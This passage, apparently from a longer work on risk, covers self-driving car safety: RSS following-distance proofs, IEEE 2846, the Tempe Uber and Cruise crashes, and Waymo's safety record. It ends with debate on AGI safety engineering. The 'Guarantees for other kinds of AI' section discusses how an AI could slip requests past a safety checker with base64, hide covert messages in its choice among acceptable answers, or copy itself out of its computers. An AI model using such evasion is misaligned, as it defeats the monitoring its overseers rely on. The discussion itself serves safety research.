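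### The safe following distance

The first rule shows most clearly where the assumptions enter. A car must keep at least this distance from the one in front:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during its response time |
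| b_min | The braking that the rear car guarantees after its response time |
| b_max | The hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, in the worst case where it is still accelerating. The next term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward as it stops. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

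Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
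| The response time is one second | 56.5 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The remaining risk is largely in these numbers. Suppose worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², but its software still assumes 4 m/s² and keeps a gap of 40.4 metres. If the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows, and the rear car speeds up during its response time, the rear car hits the front car at about 38 kilometres an hour, even though the software followed the rule throughout.

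A mistake about how hard the front car brakes can be easier to survive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes b_min as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so a rear car with good tyres can brake harder than b_min. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car can still stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4.

Designers could make the assumptions safer by choosing a very high b_max, but the car would then follow so far back that it held up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values, because these determine what every driver may expect of the others. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, which helps only if the car can tell how much grip it has.

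### How the proof works

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying the rule never hits the one in front if the assumptions hold and the front car doesn't reverse. They show that the car starts safe and that each safe period is followed by another. They call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance.

1. The car starts to move only if the situation is not dangerous.
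2. As long as the gap stays safe, there can be no crash, because the gap has to become dangerous before the cars can touch.
3. If the gap becomes dangerous, the car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than a during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder. The formula gives exactly enough room for this, even if the front car brakes at b_max.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, so the argument returns to step 2.

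Step 3 depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and engineers need to check only those two moments.

Such an argument means the car only has to check its current position and speed. Without it, a harmless-looking manoeuvre might lead to an unavoidable crash much later, and engineers would have to search every possible future to find out. The car can also consider each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit that results. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind, a requirement that could conflict with braking for one in front.

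Other researchers have checked and extended the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the rule for following another car as a formal model that theorem-proving software can handle, and proves that the rule prevents collisions along a lane. The paper also reports generating code from the model and running it in a simulator to look for cases where the simulated cars behaved differently from the model. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye wrote its rules as equations of motion and not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences.

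A more practical gap, according to Hasuo, is that engineers have to write and prove a separate rule for each kind of scenario, such as following, cutting in or crossing, and there are a huge number of scenarios. Even the simplest proof excludes some physically possible events. In Hasuo's example, a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly, and nobody would blame the car behind for hitting it.

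Hasuo suggests using the rules that exist without waiting for a complete set. A complex controller, perhaps with neural networks inside, drives most of the time. A simple module monitors the safe distances and, when the car is about to violate one, hands control to an equally simple controller that carries out the proper response. This resembles the separate protection system in a nuclear plant. Engineers can prove the simple parts safe without understanding the complex one, but only for scenarios that the rules cover. In all others, the car relies on the complex controller, whose safety is unproven.

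The proof also needs correct measurements. Mobileye addressed this by having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. If two independent systems each make a dangerous mistake about once in 32,000 hours, both will make one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This is roughly why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could propose testing the sensors on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. But fog or a low sun may affect both systems at once. The calculation then fails because the mistakes are not independent, as with the fault tree whose pump and valve shared a sensor.

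### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

If each company chose its own assumptions, a careless one could choose values that made its cars look safe. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what automated cars should assume about other road users. An IEEE presentation (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

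The standard goes through common scenarios and lists the quantities that designers must put a limit on. For a car following another vehicle, the quantity is how hard that vehicle may brake. For a car passing a cyclist, the quantities include how fast the cyclist may move sideways. Some scenarios involve people hidden behind a bus or a tree. Others involve people who cross against a signal, so designers can't assume that everyone obeys the law.

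IEEE 2846 leaves most of the numbers for others to choose. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* gives guidance on choosing them, and regulations already specified a few. German rules, for example, let designers assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². That assumption would lengthen the 40-metre gap above to 45 metres.

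How fast a car can safely drive near pedestrians depends on how fast its designer assumes they can move. IEEE's review of published measurements includes top speeds of 1.8 metres a second for people walking in a laboratory, 4.6 for people crossing illegally at junctions, and 12.4 for a runner. Someone three metres from a car's path could reach it in 1.7 seconds at the lowest speed and in a quarter of a second at the highest. A child chasing a ball will sometimes exceed 1.8 metres a second, but a car designed for 12.4 would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

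The presentation calls IEEE 2846 the only standard that offers a framework for acceptable risk. That overstates what it provides, because the definition sets no threshold for how rare an event must be before a designer may ignore it. The word "credible" causes the same difficulty here as it did in the design basis of a nuclear plant, where somebody had to decide which tsunamis were credible enough to design for. But a regulator can at least compare a written limit with measurements from the road.

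IEEE's working group also left errors in perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. The standard would not have covered the Tallinn delivery robot's misreading of a signal, and a better assumption about how buses brake would not have corrected that error.

### An argument about proof

On the discussion site LessWrong, Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, used RSS to answer people who doubted that mathematical proof could help with AI in the physical world. Engineers could start from a small operating system proved free of certain bugs, run code on it that keeps the car within the RSS rules, and measure how often the sensors fail. A neural network could still do the driving, with the proven code blocking any action that broke the rules. Manheim deliberately kept the claim narrow,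 and did not say that this would solve AI safety in general or that nobody would ever crash into such a car.

However, the original post also said that if everyone followed the rules, the cars would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this a "total misrepresentation". Habryka wrote that the road might be more slippery than the car estimated, the software might misunderstand the road's layout, or an obstruction might force cars off the road. Habryka was right about that sentence, and Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added a list of exceptions.

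Habryka was less accurate about pedestrians. He first said that the RSS rules did not mention them, then accepted that Mobileye's paper did, but called its treatment "extremely cursory" and said it assumed that pedestrians follow the rules too. But for somebody standing in a residential street, the paper requires that the car always be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away, whichever way the person moves.

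Habryka's objection is much stronger at a crossing with signals. If the car has a green light, RSS lets it assume that a pedestrian waiting at the red light will stay on the pavement. Suppose the car is doing 50 kilometres an hour when the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it needs about 19 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at roughly 30 kilometres an hour. RSS does not hold the car responsible, even though it could have stopped in under nine metres if it had slowed to 30 kilometres an hour on seeing somebody at the kerb.

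Manheim replied that nobody can demand a complete absence of harm, because only an AI that controlled everything could deliver it. That is a good answer to someone who wants zero accidents, but not to someone who wants the car to slow down near the crossing, as many human drivers would. A designer can go beyond avoiding blame without aiming for perfection, and a company that must show how many people its cars injure will have reason to do so.

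Blame is also hard to define. Another commenter asked whether a crash on an oily road is caused by the vandal who poured the oil or, if it was spilled by accident, the lorry driver who spilled it. If the road is icy, the cause might be the city that failed to salt it. The same commenter worried about incentives, because a carmaker benefits from rules that prove an accident was somebody else's fault. Hasuo presents clear liability as an advantage of RSS, since unclear liability can discourage companies from selling automated cars. Both points seem right, and they are a reason for somebody other than the carmaker to set the values.

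Habryka's broader complaint was that RSS proves things only about a "toy world", and that getting from there to a real street is the hard part. This objection is weak against the rule for following another car, because the toy world for that rule contains only a handful of quantities, and engineers can measure how hard cars brake and how quickly the software responds. But nobody has a similar list for roadworks that send traffic across a verge, so the objection is strong against any claim about driving as a whole.

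Another commenter doubted that proven code could restrain the neural network, because it would either forbid so much that the car could hardly drive or allow behavior that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that the code would mostly have to limit speed, which is easy to check. That works for following other cars and changing lanes, but he conceded that the fifth rule, on avoiding crashes that others cause, was the hardest to handle this way. He said the guarantee of not being at fault generally did not need that rule. The part that is easiest to prove therefore omits much of what protects people from each other's mistakes.

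### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, whose work on novelty detection appeared in the previous section, also replied to the post. He called Manheim's approach standard safety engineering, which handles known hazards well. A car also has to detect when its perception is unreliable. Engineers can measure this for familiar situations, but Dietterich thought it impossible to guarantee that a system will recognise everything unfamiliar. The car must also predict how toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented vehicles will move. Dietterich concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

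RSS partly answers the point about prediction, because the car doesn't need to identify an object or predict its path if it has correct limits on how fast the object can move and change direction. A person on a Onewheel is no problem as long as the rider stays within the assumed limits. But if the car classes the rider as a pedestrian with a top speed of 4.6 metres a second, and the board does 7, the limit is too low. Limits on movement also don't help when the car fails to detect an object.

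Dietterich's conclusion is therefore correct for the safety of the whole car, but it does not rule out proofs that depend on stated assumptions, such as the one behind Dietterich's own insect detector.

Manheim accepted the general claim but thought it a mistake to delay work on a solvable problem until a harder one was solved. Programmers can prove that code is free of certain bugs even though a criminal may still trick an employee into revealing a password. This argument is fair as long as nobody claims that such a proof makes the company secure or, in this case, the car safe.

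Dietterich then suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under stated assumptions. Researchers could measure progress by how much they reduced the assumptions. Manheim agreed and added the phrase to the post's title. It settles most of the disagreement between the two, who had never really differed about what RSS proves. It does less to address Habryka's concern about whether the assumptions hold on real streets.

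A shorter list of assumptions is not always safer. The single assumption that all road users behave reasonably is much riskier than four separate limits on speed and braking that engineers have measured. A better test of progress is how often the assumptions fail in use and how badly people get hurt when they do.

### Guarantees for other kinds of AI

Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI extend this approach beyond cars. Engineers write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of what must not happen in it. A checking program then lets an AI act only when there is a proof that the action is safe according to the model. Manheim suggested using such guarantees to make sure that laboratories screen every order for synthetic DNA, or that an AI can't copy itself out of the computers it runs on.

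The statement of what must not happen is harder to write than a rule for following distance. An AI that explains how to make a biological weapon has not directly harmed anyone, so a rule against causing harm might allow the explanation. Manheim would borrow from criminal law, which already forbids people to help with such an attack. Nobody can fully model how a new pathogen would affect the human body, so the checking program would refuse anything not clearly safe, including many harmless requests. Engineers would give up some usefulness to rely less on their model, much as they do when they make a car keep a longer gap.

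Critics in the same discussion pointed out that a language model's output can have hidden meanings. A user might ask for a forbidden answer in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a checker that couldn't read base64 would miss it. Manheim replied that the checker could reject whatever it didn't understand. It is harder to catch a model that hides a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, picking one can convey ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

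One commenter who was working on this hoped to limit the leak to about two bits a day by requiring a unique answer where possible and otherwise making the choice as random as possible. Another expected the computation needed to rise steeply as the limit got tighter, and thought one bit per sentence was more realistic. At that rate, a thousand sentences could carry a thousand bits, or about 125 characters, which is enough for a password.

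A guarantee also covers only the harms that someone thought to include. Another commenter listed ten ways to misuse self-driving cars, including delivering explosives and blocking roads for ransom. A car could keep the required following distance while delivering a bomb. Manheim thought that some of these cases called for locking cars whose software had been tampered with, and that separate systems should handle others, such as terrorism.

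In 2024, supporters of these proposals were still waiting for AI models that could write proofs well. AI systems have since proved major open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked some of those proofs, so writing proofs is now much less of an obstacle. But a better prover would not have helped the car with worn tyres, because its proof was already correct. Somebody still had to find out that the tyres could no longer deliver 4 m/s².

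## Since 2018: deciding that a self-driving car is safe enough

Nobody can prove in advance that a self-driving car will cope with every street, so its maker has to decide when the evidence is good enough to let it drive. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo and the victim was a 49-year-old woman crossing outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

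### What went wrong in Tempe

KQED reported that the car detected the woman, Elaine Herzberg, about six seconds before it hit her. It covered roughly 100 metres in that time. It was travelling at 39 miles an hour on impact, and a car at that speed can stop in about 20 metres of hard braking.

But the software could not classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

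The car did not need to identify Herzberg to slow down. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down as it gets closer, which reduces the danger and may also let the system recognise the object.

Uber's remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing causes. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left nobody to notice if the operator stopped watching the road. The investigators also blamed the company's safety culture and asked federal regulators to review test vehicles before allowing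 them on public roads, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards in cars whose parts all work, sorts the situations a car may meet by whether its developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A low sun that the developers know can blind the camera | An ordinary junction that the car handles well |
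| **Unknown** | A situation nobody has considered, in which the car does something dangerous | A situation nobody has considered, which the car happens to handle safely |

Developers deal with known hazards by changing the design or keeping the car out of situations where the hazards arise, and then test whether the change worked. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and long drives on public roads, and deal with any they find in the same way. After launch, they also look for hazards in the fleet's records.

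Some unknown hazards always remain because rare ones take so long to turn up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new car has 1,110 hazards its developers haven't found. Ten each occur once every 100,000 miles, 100 each occur once every 10 million miles, and 1,000 each occur once every billion miles. Suppose also that the developers notice every hazard the first time the car meets it and fix it perfectly.

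| Miles driven | Unknown hazards left | Average distance before meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,110 | 9,000 miles |
| 10 million | About 1,027 | 214,000 miles |
| 270 million | About 763 | 1.3 million miles |

After 270 million miles, the car meets an unknown hazard about 145 times less often than at the start, although more than two-thirds of the hazards remain. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would still meet one about three times a week. Real developers will do worse, since they overlook some hazards and some of their fixes fail.

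The Tempe crash doesn't fit neatly into the table. Uber's engineers surely knew, as every driver does, that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but nobody had designed the car to allow for it. Leaving a known hazard out of the design is as dangerous as never having imagined it, and much less excusable.

### What makes a risk unreasonable

Under ISO 21448, developers choose how much risk may remain. The car industry's safety standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Nolte and colleagues explain that what counts as reasonable depends on "valid societal or moral concepts". They add that some definitions of harm extend beyond physical injury to events such as a car obstructing emergency responders. Unlike ALARP, the phrase doesn't require a company to compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit. Engineers have therefore had to work out more specific tests.

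The most obvious standard is that the car should be safer than a human driver on average. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that this is necessary but not enough.

Average risk can fall even as some risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars driving the same distance would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but more pedestrians would die, and pedestrians may never use the cars. Koopman therefore wants developers to show that no vulnerable group ends up worse off.

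Koopman also rejects careless driving, even by a car with a good average safety record. A court would not excuse a human driver for running a red light just because they had avoided crashes for 20 years. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen want the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. This test catches dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

The developer should also have a sound safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires one. The National Academies explain that evidence and reasoning must support every claim in a safety case. One claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its flashing lights. The developer could support this with track tests and simulations, then check it by counting violations on the road. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate, so a company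 can follow it and still choose a weak target.

A safety case matters most before release, when the new software has no record on the road. Koopman treats careful engineering as a reason to believe that a system is safe before anyone tests it, much as Littlewood and Strigini did with their Bayesian methods. In ordinary engineering, developers write requirements, design each part to meet them and test the results against them. Koopman has said that machine learning breaks this process, since much of what a learned vision system does comes from its training data. Machine learning is only part of the problem, though, because hand-written software could also fail to account for the hidden gap between parked vehicles in Nolte and colleagues' example.

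### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Before it releases a new version of its driving software, staff check that version against approval guidelines. Waymo uses a separate safety case to examine whether this process is a good way to judge readiness. According to Waymo, the safety case describes the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the test results. Waymo (2026) has also published its acceptance criteria, which include predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

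Waymo judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. This standard is stricter than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. After release, Waymo uses crash data to check whether its approval process is working, but it does not treat a low crash rate as proof that the next version is safe enough.

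Koopman objects to developers writing their own criteria and then deciding whether they have met them, so he wants companies to follow UL 4600 and accept independent assessment. Publishing the criteria helps only a little, because outsiders also need the test results to check whether a release met them. Koopman has also warned that fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo's record to show whether its cars save lives, and that a good average doesn't excuse a dangerous pattern of driving.

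### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash:

| Crashes causing any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
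|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These intervals account only for chance in Waymo's own counts, not for error in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain any of these reductions. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found a similar pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

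The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate, because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

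The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They kept 159 of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars, those that a person would or might have reported. In 64 of these crashes, a Waymo car was driving itself with nobody at the wheel.

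Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference. This helps to explain why front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's data, since a car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

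The IIHS study also shows why Koopman's point about separate groups is hard to test early on. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so cyclists could have been much safer or much worse off. Waymo's later figures are far better evidence, with nine injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. One reason for the gap is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area and did not add unreported crashes, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Teoh and colleagues also left out minor incidents from Waymo's side of the comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate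 in San Francisco is still lower than the human rate under both methods, by 90% and 76% respectively, so the conclusion that its cars cause fewer injuries is much firmer than any particular percentage.

Part of the advantage comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's California cars were still driving nearly half their miles without a passenger in late 2026. Empty cars can't explain the large drop in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car. But if empty taxis add to traffic, the city as a whole could gain less than the rate per mile suggests.

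Nobody can calculate similar rates for most of Waymo's competitors because they do not publish enough mileage data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn’t good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Do the miles show fewer deaths?

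The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate only about one would have occurred in 50 million miles. A fleet that crashed fatally at that rate would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

The 271.3 million miles to June 2026 offer a better test. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused either, compared with the 58 it estimates for human drivers. If none of the three was fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of so few fatal crashes. The chance would be about 1 in 16 if two were fatal, and about 1 in 7 if all three were.

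A couple of deaths are therefore enough to make strong evidence weak. Waymo may have missed a case where police records were unavailable, and the human rate on its particular streets may differ from the IIHS average. Deaths have probably fallen, given the large fall in serious injuries, but the death count alone does not yet show this. The miles also span many versions of the software, not just the current one. They are weak evidence about freeway safety too, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets.

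### Cruise loses its permission to drive

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until October 2023. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and triggered the response designed for that case, pulling over out of traffic. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres.

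Cruise's engineers designed the car to pull over after a crash, which is normally sensible, but they didn't give it a reliable way to detect a person trapped underneath, who would be dragged. STPA might have revealed this hazard, since it involves examining when a command to pull over could be unsafe.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Officials said Cruise had not at first told them about the dragging. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

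Teoh and colleagues write that the Tempe and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. For Cruise, the information it left out probably mattered at least as much as the injury. A regulator can let a company keep driving after an unexpected incident if it believes the company will report the next one. Cruise had left out the most important fact about a crash, so California had little reason to trust its other evidence.

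### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation that October after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

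Waymo had accounted for school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. It also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, so two reasonable rules may have conflicted.

Waymo finished updating the software in every affected car on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall on 10 December. Meanwhile, it had received a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin, Texas, with a request to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so. The cars were evidently still driving near school buses in January 2026, because the NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on the 12th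 and 14th.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

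The update did not eliminate the hazard, but it may have reduced it. Waymo had driven roughly 135 million miles by mid-November 2025 and about another 135 million by the following June. If the update had made no difference, about half of the incidents up to June would have come after it, and more than half once later months were included. A majority after the update is therefore consistent with a fix that did very little, but also with a partial improvement, since many more people were looking for violations by then. NHTSA needs the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus to distinguish between these explanations.

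Waymo's crash comparison counts these violations only if the car hits something, so a company could have an excellent injury record while its cars repeatedly broke a rule that protects children. This is the strongest case for Koopman's separate test of careless driving. Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until it could show that they stayed stopped, and it would have lost a few hours of business in limited areas.

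Waymo has accepted that kind of restriction for other faults, narrowing the operational design domain first and repairing the software afterwards. In 2026, according to NHTSA, it recalled cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads, and tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its software could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed.

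Waymo also handled a crash differently from Cruise. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and the company told NHTSA the same day. Regulators opened an investigation but let the service continue. The child's less serious injuries and Waymo's long record were probably part of the reason, so we can't tell from these two cases how much prompt reporting mattered on its own.

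### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people would not accept a self-driving car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various rates of traffic accidents. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

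By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and by the IIHS figures, about 5.3 times fewer. Either result would just meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one. The comparison is rough because the survey took place in another country and its respondents were judging only written numbers.

Part of the demand for extra safety comes from drivers' confidence in themselves. In a 2021 study of Americans, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people tend to think they drive more safely than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that is only as safe as the average driver.

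Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a fair objection to demanding zero crashes. But people can reasonably ask more of a company that can correct the same mistake in 3,000 cars at once, especially when the mistake continues after the correction.

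Survey answers also differ from some people's behaviour, much as they did when Fischhoff's survey challenged Starr's accident statistics. In early 2025, only 13% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. In September 2026, Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California, Hubbard reports. Those rides are good evidence that many passengers accept the risk, but they don't show whether the pedestrians, cyclists and schoolchildren who share the road with the cars accept it, because those people didn't order the rides.

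## Since 2021: whether residual risk is acceptable when an AI's tasks cannot be specified

People can describe what a driverless taxi should do: take the passenger to an address, obey the traffic rules and not hurt anyone. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, including work that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can write down in advance what such a system should do. Since 2021, people who worry that AGI could cause human extinction have argued about whether ordinary safety engineering applies to it.

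### The case for ordinary practice

In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, such as finding hazards, ranking them and making the analysis clear to others. He said he was worried about extinction, but called the wholesale rejection of these practices by others who shared that worry one of the dumbest mistakes clever people had ever made. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects these remarks and later ones.

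At the end of 2022, Achiam asked researchers in alignment, who try to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want, to write a specification. He pictured hundreds of pages that set out, for each area of use, what the AI should do and "acceptable error tolerances". For example, the specification for an AI that handles a shop's refunds might forbid refunds larger than the purchase and let the AI misread one request in 10,000, and the shop could test whether the AI met both requirements.

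In 2023 he argued for working field by field because businesses want to hand decisions to AI, so a safety plan that relies on keeping power and resources away from it will fail. He proposed that developers instead study the decisions an AI will make in each field and limit them, for example by capping how much it may spend on its own retraining. Mowshowitz agrees that ordinary practices are necessary but doubts that they are enough. Businesses also want general-purpose agents that carry out loosely described tasks, which works against narrow specifications.

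Achiam and Mowshowitz also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Achiam put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at about one in a million. If he is right, most failures will be survivable, and engineers can learn from them as they do in other fields. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can be that sure their own reasoning is free of mistakes. NASA's managers were similarly confident when they put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

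Achiam has since left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### What engineers know before a launch

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, answered Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert in that kind of work, but he saw how his colleagues did it. By his account, they:

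- know exactly what the device must do in every situation that matters. A sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift.
- know the temperatures, vibrations and other conditions it will face.
- understand it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, and to allow for parts that fail.
- run simulations and laboratory tests that yield a lot of data instead of a simple pass or fail. If the measurements don't match the calculations, something may be missing from the engineers' understanding.
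- check every step of the build, and work in an organisation that studies its faults and near misses.

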